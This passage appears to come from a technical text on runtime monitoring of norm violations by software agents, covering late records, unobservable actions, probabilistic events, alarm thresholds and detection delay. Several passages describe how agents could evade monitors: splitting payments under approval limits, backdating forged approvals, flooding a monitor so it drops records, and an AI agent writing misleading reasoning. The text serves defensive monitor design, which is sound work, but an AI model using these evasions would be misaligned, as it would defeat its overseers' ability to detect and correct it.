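With several sources, the slowest one holds back the watermark, and errors in the machines' clocks make event times themselves uncertain.

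### Treating gaps as unknown

*Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2019) describes a monitor that avoids wrong accusations without assuming any limit on delays. The monitor keeps track of gaps, the parts of the timeline where records may still be missing. At the start, the whole timeline is a single gap. A record with event time 3 splits it into one gap before 3 and one after. The monitor removes a gap only when it receives information that nothing happened in it. Sequence numbers can provide this information. If a source's records numbered 7 and 8 have both arrived, the source did nothing worth recording between them.

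The monitor then evaluates formulas with three truth values: true, false and unknown. "True or unknown" is true because the unknown part cannot change the result, while "true and unknown" is unknown. Basin and colleagues prove that filling a gap can turn "unknown" into "true" or "false" but can never reverse a true or false verdict.

For a single payment of 600 to p9 at minute 130, such a monitor would output "unknown" for N1, because it could not rule out an approval in one of the gaps. When the approval arrived at minute 170, the output would change to "true", even if other gaps remained open. The monitor would never report a violation that it later had to withdraw.

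Gaps in the records also benefit guilty agents. If the monitor has seen no approval for p9, it can report a violation only after it has closed every gap in the preceding 24 hours that might contain one. If one numbered record is lost for good, its gap never closes and the verdict stays unknown. Basin and colleagues guarantee that the monitor eventually reports every violation it should, but only if all messages arrive within a finite time.

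Another remedy is to hold records back for a while and sort them by event time before checking them. Basin and colleagues object that this delays reports that the monitor could already make safely. In one of their examples, a customer who makes a transaction of more than 2,000 dollars may not make another for three days. Two records can prove a violation, so the monitor can report it as soon as it has both, even if records from the time between them are still missing.

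### Recomputing the window or updating it

An engine that reports early needs a way to revise its conclusions, and RTEC uses overlapping windows. If the window is longer than the time between queries, each query covers part of the period that earlier queries covered and includes any records from that period that have since arrived. With a 120-minute window and queries every ten minutes, the query at minute 170 covers (50,170]. RTEC recomputes every interval in the window from scratch, finds the approval at minute 90, and no longer derives the violation at minute 130.

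Most of this work repeats what the engine did at minute 160. Tsilionis, Artikis and Paliouras (2022), in *Incremental Event Calculus for Run-Time Reasoning*, describe a version of RTEC that updates only what has changed. It stores the points at which each fluent started and ended, together with the lists of newly added and withdrawn records and intervals. At each query it works through the fluents level by level in these steps:

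1. Delete a stored start or end point if a condition that it relied on has gone, or if something that had to be absent has now turned up.
2. Add new points that the late records or the retractions make possible.
3. Build the intervals from the points that are left.
4. Compare these with the previous intervals, and pass the differences up to the fluents that depend on them.

Suppose the fluent flagged(p9) starts when a large payment is made to p9 and no approval holds. At minute 160, the engine has stored a start point for it at minute 130. The approval arrives by the next query and creates an interval for "approved" that begins after minute 90. This interval contains minute 130, so step 1 deletes the start point and the flag disappears. The engine does not touch anything related to p7.

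How much computation updating saves depends on how much has changed. Tsilionis and colleagues show that, in the worst case for full recomputation, updating takes less computation if n × e / m is less than 1, where n is the number of late or withdrawn items for each condition, e is the number of conditions in a rule, and m is the number of time points in the overlap between the two windows. With one late item per condition, two conditions and an overlap of 110 minutes, the ratio is about 0.02. If most of the records change between queries, full recomputation may be just as good.

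The 2022 version of the incremental engine does not support effects that expire or definitions that depend on each other. It could withdraw the flag on p9, but it would need further work to handle the deadline in N2 or the 24-hour limit on approvals.

Both versions of RTEC discard records from before the window, so the window serves as a watermark, but there is no guarantee that older records won't arrive. A company that treats a violation as final once it has left the window is relying on a setting that someone may have chosen for speed.

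### Acting on a provisional verdict

At minute 130, the company has a provisional verdict that two agents have made an unapproved payment. It could wait until after minute 220 to act, but if a1 is paying out money without approval, waiting gives a1 another 90 minutes to continue. If the company acts at once, it may punish agents that have done nothing wrong, as it would here.

The sensible response depends mainly on whether the company can undo it. Asking a1 for the approval takes almost no effort, and in this case it would probably have settled the matter. Holding further payments to p9 is more serious, but the company can release them when the approval arrives. A fine can in principle be reversed, but removing an agent from its role may not be reversible, since other agents will have taken over its work and a supplier whose bill went unpaid may have stopped delivering. Measures that may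 be irreversible should wait for a final verdict, and a temporary measure should end automatically when the monitor withdraws the verdict behind it.

The company also has to decide how to treat a suspension if the accusation behind it turns out to be false. In the earlier example, a1 pays a bill at minute 150 while suspended. If suspension is a fluent that the engine derives from the violation of N1, revising the verdict at minute 170 also removes the past suspension, so the payment was never forbidden. If the manager has the institutional power to suspend agents and the order is a separate event, the late approval does not erase it, so a1 disobeyed a valid order, even though the order was based on a mistake. Either rule is defensible, but an engine that recomputes everything from event times will apply the first one to derived suspensions even if nobody chose it.

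Revision also gives agents a reason to tamper with the records. The monitor cannot distinguish a genuine approval that arrives 80 minutes late from one forged at minute 165 and backdated to minute 90. Heinzl and Nissl warn that a forged sequence of event times can be consistent, so checking the times against each other does not prove that a record is authentic. The company should therefore accept late approvals only from a source that the agents do not control. It should also keep each record's arrival time and the monitor's earlier verdicts. An auditor can then see that the monitor reported a violation at minute 130, and which record led it to withdraw that report at minute 170.

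## What a monitor cannot observe

The approval for p9 eventually arrived. Now suppose that the manager can also approve payments by phone, and nobody records the calls. In one run, the manager approves a payment of 900 to p7 by phone, and a1 makes it. In another run, a1 makes the same payment without asking anybody. The first run complies with N1 and the second violates it, but the monitor receives the same record, pay(a1,p7,900), in both. Waiting does not help, because no record of the call will arrive.

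The argument that no monitor can judge both runs correctly has four steps:

1. A monitor's verdict depends only on the records it receives and on what its designers built into it.
2. A compliant run and a violating run produce the same records.
3. The monitor therefore gives both runs the same verdict.
4. If the verdict is "violated", it is a false alarm in the compliant run. If it is "complied with", the monitor misses the violation in the other run. If it is "undecided", the monitor accuses nobody wrongly, but it still misses the violation.

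Neither a better algorithm nor randomization changes this, since a monitor that tossed a coin would raise the alarm equally often in both runs. A solution is possible only at step 2. The company can add a source of records that makes the runs look different, such as the phone company's call list. It can change the norm so that both runs have the same status. Or it may know something that rules out one of the runs, for instance that the manager was in surgery all day and could not have taken a call.

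### When a monitor suffices for a norm

*Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout, 2013) turns this argument into a test for monitors. It models every run that the system can have and defines a norm as the set of runs that comply with it. For each actual run r, m(r) is the set of possible runs consistent with the monitor's observations. The monitor detects a violation if every run in m(r) violates the norm, and compliance if every run in m(r) complies. Otherwise it returns "indifference", which corresponds to "undecided". In the phone example, m(r) contains both runs, so the monitor returns "indifference".

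A monitor is sound for a norm if every violation it detects is real, and complete if it detects every violation. A monitor that is both is called sufficient. (Bulling and colleagues call a false accusation a "false negative", though the usual term is "false positive".) A monitor is sound whenever m(r) is certain to contain the actual run, because if every run in m(r) violates the norm, the actual run does too. A noisy camera can break this condition by ruling out the actual run.

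Completeness is harder to achieve. The monitors in the paper test formulas of linear temporal logic, and each test separates the runs that satisfy the formula from those that do not. Such a monitor is always sound, and it is sufficient exactly when no compliant run is indistinguishable from a violating one.

In the main example, two cars approach a narrow stretch of road from opposite ends. The car from the right has priority, and the two must never be on the narrow stretch together. A monitor that checks only whether the left car crosses before the right car detects some violations, but it misses a run in which both cars enter together and leave together. Three other tests each check one condition at the moment the left car enters: whether the right car is waiting, is already on the narrow stretch and stays there, or enters at the same time. None is sufficient alone. A run in which the left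 car never enters trivially satisfies every test, so each test puts that harmless run in the same class as a violation. Combined, the three tests separate all the violations from all the compliant runs.

Combining monitors helps because n tests can distinguish up to 2^n classes. Suppose a norm requires exactly one of two managers to sign a contract. A monitor that observes only one manager's signature can never determine whether the agents have complied, but combining it with a monitor that observes the other manager's signature always makes this possible.

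Bulling and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given monitor is sufficient is PSPACE-complete, as is deciding whether some combination of the available monitors is sufficient. Both problems can be solved with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the model and the formulas, but all known algorithms can take exponential time. Model checking for linear temporal logic is also PSPACE-complete, so checking a monitor is about as hard as checking the system itself. Both checks require a model of the system, which an observer of other people's agents often lacks. A company can still test monitors on a simplified model before paying for them. Krzisch, Oren and Meneguzzi, in *Bounded-Monitor Placement in Normative Environments*, study how to choose monitors within a budget when each one has a cost and covers part of the domain.

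### Weakening the norm to what the monitor can see

If better monitors are too expensive or impossible, the company can change the norm. *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) describes a monitor by the conditions it can check in each state of the system. The new norm may use only those conditions and must meet two requirements. Every violation of the new norm must also be a violation of the original, so that nobody is penalized unfairly. Among all norms that meet this requirement, the new one must miss as few violations of the original as possible.

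Their norms have a condition that activates them, a required or forbidden state, and a deadline. The best approximation adjusts each part in the agent's favour:

| Part of the norm | Obligation | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Activates the norm only when it certainly holds | Activates the norm only when it certainly holds |
| Required or forbidden state | Anything that might be the required state fulfils the norm | Only what is certainly the forbidden state violates it |
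| Deadline | Passes only when it has certainly been reached | Ends the prohibition as soon as it might have been reached |

In their example, the speed limit is 60 miles per hour, and cars drive at 60, 70 or 80. The camera can detect only whether a car is going faster than 70. The closest norm that it can enforce perfectly forbids 80, so drivers going 70 are not caught. N2 would need a similar approximation if the bank reported payment times only to the hour. A payment at minute 100 would be recorded as falling between minutes 60 and 120, so until minute 240 the monitor could not establish that the deadline had passed. An agent could then file the receipt 20 minutes late without being caught.

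The calculation can be slow because it goes through all combinations of answers to the monitor's questions and of the facts mentioned in the norm, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. Alechina and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption in cryptography, no method can avoid this in the worst case. The slowness matters little for a norm such as N2, which mentions only a few facts.

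The problem is more serious if the manager can approve any payment by phone, because the monitor can then never establish that an approval is missing, and the best approximation of N1 forbids nothing. The practical solution is to accept only recorded approvals. This norm is stricter than N1 and is not an approximation in the sense of Alechina and colleagues, because an agent with a genuine approval by phone would violate it without violating N1. It makes violations observable but also forbids some harmless payments, which seems fair if the company tells the agents beforehand.

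Alechina and colleagues say that agents need to know which norms are actually in force to decide rationally whether to comply. But an agent that knows about the camera also knows that it can drive at 70. The monitor may therefore miss more violations once agents learn how the company has weakened the norm.

### Reconstructing actions that nobody saw

A monitor often cannot change norms set by laws and contracts. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* gives the example of online marketplaces such as eBay, which cannot rewrite trading law to fit what they can observe. It therefore leaves the norm and the monitor unchanged and infers unseen actions from their effects. Legal authorities similarly infer a black-market sale they could not observe from the money laundering that follows it.

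The paper's example has three robots that move between six offices, a to f. A norm forbids moving into an office while another robot is in it. Cameras cover only some of the corridors. At the start, r1 is in office a, r2 in d and r3 in e. The robots then make these moves:

| Robot | First move | Second move |
|---|---|---|
| r1 | a to b, seen | b to c, seen |
| r2 | d to a, unseen | a to e, unseen |
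| r3 | e to a, unseen | a to b, seen |

A monitor that uses only the moves it has observed detects no violation in the first round. But the camera recorded r3 leaving office a in the second round, so r3 must have moved there from e in the first. Robot r1 was in a at the time, so r3 violated the norm. The corridors from d lead only to a and e, which were both occupied, so r2 violated the norm whichever way it went. The paper calls the violation by r3 "identified", because the monitor can infer the exact move, and the violation by r2 "discovered", because the monitor can infer only that a violation occurred.

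Full reconstruction searches for every combination of unseen actions consistent with what the monitor knows about the states before and after. It accepts only the actions that appear in all combinations. Here there are two combinations, one with r2 going to a and one with r2 going to e. Both contain r3's move from e to a. The search time grows exponentially.

Approximate reconstruction considers each unseen robot separately and lists the actions that it could have taken. If only one is possible, the algorithm accepts it, updates its information about the states, and rechecks the remaining robots, since their options may have narrowed. If several actions are possible and all are forbidden, the algorithm reports a discovered violation. It runs in polynomial time, but it can miss connections between robots, such as an action that is possible only if another robot helps.

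Criado and Such tested both methods in simulations with randomly placed corridors and cameras. The robots chose their moves at random for 100 steps, and each simulation was repeated 100 times. The first set of simulations used large buildings, with 3 to 500 offices and 2 to 250 robots. Full reconstruction was too slow for these, so a second set used 3 to 10 offices and 2 to 5 robots. The table shows the percentage of violations each method detected, with a plus sign between identified and discovered violations.

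| Corridors with cameras | Large: seen moves only | Large: approximate | Small: seen moves only | Small: full | Small: approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 | 14 + 9 | 16 | 32 | 32 + 6 |
| 40% | 31 | 40 + 12 | 32 | 68 | 67 + 5 |
| 60% | 55 | 71 + 10 | 56 | 88 | 88 + 3 |
| 80% | 78 | 91 + 4 | 76 | 99 | 99 + 0 |

In small buildings with cameras in 40% of the corridors, reconstruction more than doubled the share of violations detected. The approximate method did about as well as the full one, but this scenario is easy for it because there is only one norm and no robot's move depends on another's. Criado and Such also generated random scenarios with several norms and interdependent actions. In small scenarios of this kind, a monitor that observed 40% of the actions detected 32% of violations without reconstruction, 45% with the approximate method and 56% with the full one.

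Approximate reconstruction helps more when agents have fewer possible actions. In large buildings with as few corridors as offices, it raised the share of violations identified from 51% to 98%. When every office had a corridor to every other, it raised the share only from 42% to 49% and discovered another 7%. This is discouraging for monitoring agents with general-purpose tools, because an agent with command-line access has too many possible actions to list, far more than a robot choosing between two exits.

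The simulated robots move at random and do not try to avoid the cameras. An agent trying to break a norm undetected would take the unwatched corridor whenever it could, so the simulations probably overstate how well either method would work against such an agent.

Both methods also assume that the monitor has a complete list of possible actions, that each action always has the same effect, and that only the agents' actions change the state. If these assumptions hold, reconstruction never reports a violation that didn't happen. But in the office example the only action is "move", and every robot must act in every round. If r2 had broken down and stayed in d, the monitor would still have inferred that it moved into an occupied office.

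### Events that are only probably right

So far, the records that reach the monitor have been accurate, even if some were missing. But many monitors get their events from a program that interprets raw data and can make mistakes. In video surveillance, for example, it may label a running person as walking. In the bill-paying company, approvals might arrive as ordinary emails, and a classifier would estimate how likely each email is to be an approval.

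The simplest approach is to accept every event above some level of confidence and discard the rest. Skarlatidis, Artikis and colleagues (2012), in *A Probabilistic Logic Programming Event Calculus*, instead carry the probabilities through the rules. Their system, Prob-EC, runs on ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts can have probabilities. Events, fluents and inertia work as in the ordinary Event Calculus, but the answer is a probability.

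If the events are independent, the probability that a fluent holds can be updated one step at a time. Let P(T) be the probability that the fluent holds at time T, s(T) the probability that something starts it at T, and e(T) the probability that something ends it at T. Then:

```
P(T+1) = s(T) + (1 - s(T)) * P(T) * (1 - e(T))
```

The fluent holds at the next moment if something starts it now, or if nothing does but it already held and nothing ends it. Suppose the classifier finds three emails about p9:

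| Minute | Email | Classifier's probability | Probability that an approval is in force afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | Seems to approve payments | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| 110 | Seems to confirm the approval | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.88 |
| 120 | May withdraw the approval | 0.4 | 0.88 × 0.6 = 0.53 |

By inertia, the probability that the approval is in force remains 0.53 at minute 130, when the two payments of 300 count as one payment of 600. If the payments are certain and the approval would cover them, the probability of a violation is 0.47. A monitor that accepted only events with a probability above 0.5 would have kept both approvals, discarded the withdrawal and reported compliance without indicating any uncertainty.

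Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose a classifier gives an ambiguous email a 0.2 probability of being an approval, and ten replies quote it. If the classifier treats each reply as a new approval with the same probability, the ten replies alone give a probability of 1 − 0.8^10, or about 0.89, even though the evidence is one doubtful sentence. Video has the same problem because consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a detector is likely to repeat its mistakes.

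Skarlatidis and colleagues compared Prob-EC with Crisp-EC, their earlier version without probabilities, on 28 surveillance videos from the CAVIAR project. The task was to recognise people meeting, moving together, fighting or leaving an object behind. The researchers report that Prob-EC does better under certain conditions, but not in every case. The test was rather favourable to both systems because actors staged the scenes and people labelled the short activities by hand. The original labels had no category for abrupt motion, which made some activities hard to recognise, so the researchers added it themselves. A company usually cannot do this when its log lacks a relevant type of event.

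The rules can be uncertain too. "An email from the manager that contains the word 'approved' is an approval" is usually true, but the manager may be writing about a holiday request. Skarlatidis and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilistic Event Calculus for Event Recognition*, address this problem with MLN-EC, a system that uses Markov logic to weight each rule by how much confidence it deserves. They tested it on the CAVIAR videos with imperfect definitions and incomplete records. Markov logic also does not have to treat unproven statements as false, so it handles missing records better than RTEC. Mantenoglou (2023), in *An Event Calculus for Run-Time Reasoning*, lists probabilistic reasoning as future work for RTEC, although faulty ship transmitters already produce wrong or empty values in its maritime applications.

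### Where to set the alarm threshold

A monitor that outputs a probability needs a threshold for raising an alarm. The right threshold depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of missing a violation that an alarm would have stopped. If the probability of a violation is p, raising the alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and staying silent has an expected cost of p × M. Raising the alarm is therefore better when:

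```
p > F / (F + M)
```

Suppose a missed violation costs the company the 600 it paid out. If the alarm only leads someone to ask a1 for the approval, a false alarm may cost 5 in staff time, and the threshold is 5/605, or less than 1%. If the alarm suspends both agents, and wrongly suspending them costs 1,400 in late fees, the threshold is 1,400/2,000, or 70%. At a probability of 0.47, the company should ask about the approval but not suspend either agent. A single monitor can have several thresholds, one for each response.

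If the probability of a violation fluctuated around the threshold, the alarm would start and stop repeatedly. One remedy is to evaluate whole intervals instead of single moments, so that a short dip does not split one suspected violation into two.

The formula works only if the probabilities are calibrated, which means that about 47% of the cases assigned a probability of 0.47 are violations. A classifier's confidence scores are often not calibrated, particularly if half of its training examples were violations, since violations may be very rare in a real stream.

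### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that 0.1% of agent-days contain a violation, where an agent-day is one agent working for one day. The monitor detects 95% of violations and raises a false alarm on 1% of the days without one. Out of 100,000 agent-days, 100 contain a violation and 99,900 do not:

| | Violation | No violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| No alarm | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |
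| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 8.7%, are real. A company with 100 agents would get a false alarm roughly every day and a real one about every ten or eleven days. Staff who investigate these alarms might soon stop taking them seriously.

The alarm is informative because it raises the probability of a violation from 0.1% to 8.7%. But even with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate, the company should not punish an agent because of a single alarm.

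Detecting more violations would hardly help. Even with 100% detection, only 9.1% of alarms would be real. If the company instead reduced false alarms to 0.1% of clean days and left detection at 95%, 48.7% of alarms would be real. For rare violations, a designer should therefore work on the false alarm rate first.

A monitor that applies N1 exactly as written can have the same problem, even without a classifier. If the system loses the record of a needed approval on 1% of clean days, the monitor raises a false alarm on each of those days. If monitoring deters agents from committing violations, real alarms fall while false alarms stay about the same, so a larger share of alarms is false.

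A second check could help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first's. If it also had the same error rates, about 90% of the cases that failed both checks would be real violations, although the two checks together would miss about 10% of violations. But two programs that read the same log are unlikely to make independent errors, because a lost record that makes a compliant run look like a violation does so for both. The second check should use another source, for example by asking the manager whether the approval exists.

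### Norms on meaning and intent

A monitor cannot detect violations of some norms by matching patterns in the order or content of events. Suppose the company adds the norm that agents must be honest with suppliers, and a1 writes to p9, "We have sent your money." The message can have the same sender, time and text whether a1 is being honest or lying.

Checking whether the message is true is the easier part. The monitor can compare it with the payment records, but a program or person must first work out what the message claims. That interpretation can be wrong, so the result is only probable, and when violations are rare, even a small error rate can make many of the alerts false. Vague messages are harder to check because a statement such as "We are doing everything we can" does not correspond to any record.

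If a1 sends a false message, it may be lying or mistaken. To tell which, the company needs evidence of what a1 knew when it wrote the message, and a log of what a1 received from its tools can provide some. If the bank's system returned "payment failed" to a1 at minute 100 and a1 told p9 at minute 105 that the money was on its way, a mistake is less likely, although a1 may have misread the reply. The company could also replace the norm with one that a monitor can check: after a failed payment, an agent may not tell the supplier that it has paid until a later attempt succeeds. This norm leaves out many kinds of dishonesty, but a monitor needs only the bank's reply and a clear message to detect a violation.

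Alechina and colleagues give a similar example in which a university requires lecturers to return feedback to students by a deadline. A program can hardly judge the quality of feedback, but it can check that the message contains a grade and a minimum amount of text on each part of the work. A message that fails the check is not proper feedback, so the check rarely flags a lecturer wrongly. A lecturer can still satisfy it with several paragraphs of useless text, much as an agent can satisfy N2 with a blank receipt.

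Intent is even harder to observe. Suppose the company wants to know whether a1 splits payments to avoid approval. One split payment proves little, since the supplier may have sent two bills. A long series of payments just under 500 is stronger evidence, particularly if the bills behind them were larger. The company could also test the agent on copies of old tasks with the approval limit raised from 500 to 700. If a1 then splits bills into payments just under 700, the limit is evidently influencing its choices. This evidence comes from comparing many runs, so a monitor that follows a single run cannot produce it.

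If a1 is built on a language model, the company may also have the reasoning the model wrote before acting. A sentence such as "I will split this so that nobody has to approve it" would be strong evidence of intent. Its absence is much weaker evidence of innocence, because the text may leave out what actually determined the choice, and an agent willing to mislead a supplier might also write misleading reasoning.

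## Speed and the delay between act and verdict

A monitor that has every record it needs and a correct version of the norm can still detect a violation too late. The agents in the payment example act a few times an hour, but a program can make hundreds of payments while someone reads an alert about the first.

"Real-time" is often used loosely to mean fast, but it is more useful as a limit on delay. A real-time monitor reaches each verdict within a stated time after the act, or after the deadline if the violation is a failure to act. The time from the act to the verdict is the detection delay. The limit may be a millisecond or an hour, depending on what the company wants to do with the verdict, but it must hold even when the system is busy.

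Throughput is the number of events a monitor can process per second. A program that checks each day's log at night may have very high throughput, but its detection delay can reach 24 hours.

Low throughput causes delay when records have to queue. In the simplest queueing model, records arrive at random and each takes a random time to process. If they arrive at an average rate of λ per second and the engine can process μ per second, the average delay is 1/(μ − λ) seconds. For an engine that can process 1,000 records per second, this gives:

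| Records arriving per second | Average delay |
|---|---|
| 500 | 2 milliseconds |
| 900 | 10 milliseconds |
| 990 | 100 milliseconds |
| 999 | 1 second |
| 1,010 | Keeps growing, to about 36 seconds after an hour |

An engine that runs close to its limit can therefore miss its bound even though it keeps up on average.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) measures both speed and delay for intrusion detectors by replaying a 36-hour log at up to 100,000 times its original speed. On one processor core, a detector that looks for known attack signatures could process 1.07 million events per second, and one that models sequences of events could process 85,000. For the signature detector and two others, 99% of alerts came within 10 seconds at speeds of up to 10,000 times the original. At that speed the whole log replays in 13 seconds, so 10 seconds is most of the replay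 if the delay is measured in clock time. These detectors don't check norms, but the results suggest that simple rules will rarely overload a modern computer.

### A delay budget

Most of a norm monitor's delay can come from outside the engine. Suppose a1 pays 900 to a payee for whom the monitor has no record of approval, and the monitor runs a query every ten minutes. As before, every record arrives within 90 minutes of its event. The table shows how the worst-case delay adds up, in seconds, for a provisional verdict and for a verdict that waits for late records.

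| Stage | Provisional verdict | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Transport of the payment record | 2 | 2 |
| Waiting for late records | 0 | 5,398 |
| Waiting for the next query | 600 | 600 |
| Computation | 3 | 3 |
| **Detection delay** | **605** | **6,003** |
| Response: somebody reads the alert and blocks a1 | 300 | 300 |
| **Time until a1 stops** | **905** | **6,303** |

If a1 makes such a payment every ten seconds, it makes about 90 more before anyone stops it, worth 81,000. If the company waits for a final verdict, a1 makes about 630 more. When agents are this fast, the company has to act on provisional verdicts and use measures it can undo.

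The next table shows how much each improvement would help if the company acts on the provisional verdict.

| Change | Time until a1 stops | Further payments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 905 seconds | 90 |
| An engine that is twice as fast | 903.5 seconds | 90 |
| An automatic block within one second of the verdict | 606 seconds | 60 |
| A query every ten seconds | 315 seconds | 31 |
| Both the automatic block and the frequent queries | 16 seconds | 1 |

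Faster computation would barely shorten the delay here. It would matter if the company wanted to run queries even more often, because an engine that takes three seconds per query falls behind when a new query starts every two seconds.

### How long RTEC takes

In 2022, Mantenoglou and colleagues made the measurements most relevant to norms when they tested the version of RTEC that handles cyclic definitions on one desktop PC (Intel Core i7-4770 at 3.4 GHz, 16 GB of memory). Two of the test streams, from the committee vote and NetBill, were synthetic and included agents that break the rules, such as a chair who closes the ballot before everybody has voted and consumers who do not honour their contracts. The engine had to compute, among other things, when each agent had permission, power or an obligation to act.

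| Window, in time points | Events per window, voting | Intervals computed, voting | Events per window, NetBill | Intervals computed, NetBill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 108 | 13,000 | 5,000 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 132 | 27,000 | 6,000 |
| 40 | 2,000 | 232 | 53,000 | 12,000 |
| 80 | 4,000 | 464 | 106,000 | 24,000 |

The researchers ran each test with and without the cache that stores intermediate answers, averaged the times over 100 windows, and stopped any run that needed more than ten seconds per window. Both versions computed the same intervals. On the largest window, the engine exceeded ten seconds for both protocols without the cache but stayed below ten seconds with it.

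In the worst case, the cost is O(ωk) with the cache and O(ω²rk) without it, where ω is the length of the window, k the cost of determining whether a fluent takes or loses a value at one time point, and r the number of fluent values in the cycle. The second bound is ωr times larger, or 320 times larger for the status of a motion, which has four values, with a window of 80 time points. Mantenoglou and colleagues describe the measured times without the cache as growing exponentially with the window. Exponential growth would exceed their bound, but four window sizes are too few to determine the shape of the curve.

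RTEC was also compared with jREC, an implementation of the Reactive Event Calculus, on the status of motions alone. Going from 800 to 6,400 events per window barely affected RTEC's running time, whereas jREC needed considerably more time. On definitions without cycles, the new version of RTEC took about as long as the original, so the cache adds little overhead when it isn't needed.

The ship monitoring tests used real position signals, with artificial delays added to 40% of the events. The table shows the results for a 16-hour window. The last row gives the number of events divided by the time.

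| | Around Brest, France | All European seas |
|---|---|---|
| Ships in the dataset | 5,000 | 34,000 |
| Events per window | 42,000 | 1,431,000 |
| Intervals computed | 12,000 | 479,000 |
| Time per window | Just over 1.5 seconds | Just under 3 minutes |
| Events per second of computation | About 28,000 | About 8,000 |

The European windows contain 34 times as many events but take about 120 times as long to process, so scaling up the time for a small stream doesn't predict the time for a large one. Even so, three minutes is short compared with the two hours between queries in a related test. At that rate, the engine would be idle most of the day, but an illegal transfer of goods at sea could go unreported for two hours and three minutes.

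That related test measured how delayed events affect accuracy. The researchers delayed 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% or 80% of the Brest events and used windows of 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours. They used the F1 score to compare the resulting intervals with those the engine computed from the same stream without delays. This score combines the share of reported results that are correct with the share of correct results that are reported. Accuracy suffered with short windows, and the researchers conclude that ship monitoring needs longer ones. The two-hour window does not overlap with the previous one, so a record that arrives too late for its query is lost. The F1 score here measures only agreement with the engine's own output on complete data, not whether the ships were fishing or transferring goods.

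When events arrive late, short windows lose a larger share of their records than long ones. In a test of an incremental version of RTEC, Tsilionis and colleagues delayed some events in the Brest stream by an average of about 96 hours, far longer than usual. A 12-hour window contained 17,000 events on average when 5% of events were delayed, but only 4,000 when 80% were, a loss of about three quarters. For a week-long window, the number fell by about a fifth, from 249,000 to 194,000. Long windows need more computation, but incremental updating reduces the extra work. On European ship data with natural delays and hourly queries, the incremental engine was about 18% faster than ordinary RTEC for a one-hour window and about 82% faster for a 16-hour window.

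### Engine tests from 2025

*Handling out-of-order input arrival in CEP engines on the edge* (Kyrama and Gounaris, 2025) describes LimeCEP, an engine that combines early reporting with waiting for late events. It looks for matches only when an event arrives that could complete one, and reports them immediately. If a late event affects earlier matches, the engine recomputes them and sends a correction. When more than about 10% of events arrive out of order, it also waits before recomputing. The wait is the out-of-order share multiplied by the pattern's window, so with 20% of events out of order, it would be 12 minutes for the split-payment pattern's 60-minute window.

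Kyrama and Gounaris compared LimeCEP with three other engines on patterns such as "an A, one or more Bs, then a C". When each event had a 20% probability of being out of order and the engines could skip events freely, the results were:

| Engine | Share of reported matches that were correct | Share of correct matches reported |
|---|---|---|
| SASE | About 8–10% | About 8–10% |
| FlinkCEP | 25–30% | Almost 40% |
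| SASEXT | About 50% | About 80% |
| LimeCEP with corrections | 100% | 100% |

The stream in this test had only 20 events, and none arrived extremely late, so the perfect score may not hold for longer streams or longer delays. In separate tests with 10,000 events, the reported delay was up to a million times shorter than the competing systems' delay.

LimeCEP may be less suitable for monitoring norms. It discards events that arrive much later than usual for their source, and one of these could be the approval that clears an agent. It also corrects a wrong match only if a longer match replaces it. A late approval can show that an accusation was wrong without producing a longer match, so LimeCEP might not correct the accusation.

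Patterns that add up values still lack the strong guarantee that complex event logic gives for simpler patterns. *A formal query language and automata model for aggregation* (2026) formally defines patterns that add up values, but leaves an algorithm that processes each event in constant time to future work. For N1, keeping a running total for each payee avoids the problem.

During an incident, the company may also want to add a rule while the engine is running. In *OCEP*'s (2025) tests of a healthcare system, installing one rule took 3.12 seconds on an idle engine and 8.21 seconds when 48,000 events arrived per second. Writing the rule takes much longer, but installation is another delay that grows when the system is busiest.

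### Dropping records under load

If records arrive faster than the engine can process them, the engine can either let the queue grow or drop some of the work (load shedding). Zhao, Nguyen and Weidlich (2020), cited in *SHARP* (2025), distinguish input-based shedding, which drops events before the engine processes them, from state-based shedding, which drops partial matches.

How dropped records affect verdicts depends on the norm. Suppose the engine drops 10% of records at random. It detects a payment split in two only if it keeps both records, which has a probability of 0.9², or 81%. For a payment split in three, the probability is 0.9³, or about 73%. So the more parts an agent splits a payment into, the more likely the monitor is to miss the violation.

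Dropping approvals instead causes false alarms. If agents make 1,000 large payments, each with its own approval, and each record has an independent 10% chance of being dropped, the monitor will keep the payment but lose the approval in about 90 cases (1,000 × 0.9 × 0.1). It will then flag an agent that did nothing wrong. Dropping a partial match of a pattern without negation can only hide a violation, but dropping state that records an approval in force causes a false alarm.

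A norm monitor should therefore choose which events to drop by their type. It can first drop records that no norm applies to, but it should keep payments, approvals and receipts in a queue, even if this delays the verdict. If it has to drop some of these too, it should record the gap and mark the affected verdicts "unknown" rather than "violated". Random dropping would also let an agent hide a violation by flooding the monitor with harmless events just before it breaks a rule.

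### Violations that are over before the verdict

Suppose the company reduces the time until a1 stops to 16 seconds. A single payment takes less than a second, so a1 can still violate N1 once. The general argument is:

1. The monitor reaches its verdict some time after the act, and the response takes further time.
2. The act takes full effect before the response does.
3. Nobody can undo the effect afterwards.
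4. The company can therefore detect the violation but not prevent it or its harm.

The conclusion holds for a single act that meets these conditions, such as an email that reveals a secret. It doesn't hold for a long series of acts, because a response to the first can stop the rest. It also fails if the company can delay the act until the monitor has checked it, reverse its effect, or foresee it.

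Payments are easy to hold. At minute 130, a gate detects that a2's payment would bring the total for p9 to 600 without a recorded approval. The gate can queue the payment rather than refuse it, then release it when the approval arrives at minute 170, so p9 gets the money 40 minutes late. If no approval arrived, only a1's payment of 300, which needs no approval on its own, would have left the account. The gate must check payments to the same payee one at a time, because two payments of 300 submitted in the same second could otherwise both pass.

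The company only has to hold doubtful payments, because the gate can release a payment at once if it already has a record of sufficient approval. But holding is useless for an act that loses its value within seconds, such as an order to buy shares at the current price, and for any act that bypasses the gate.

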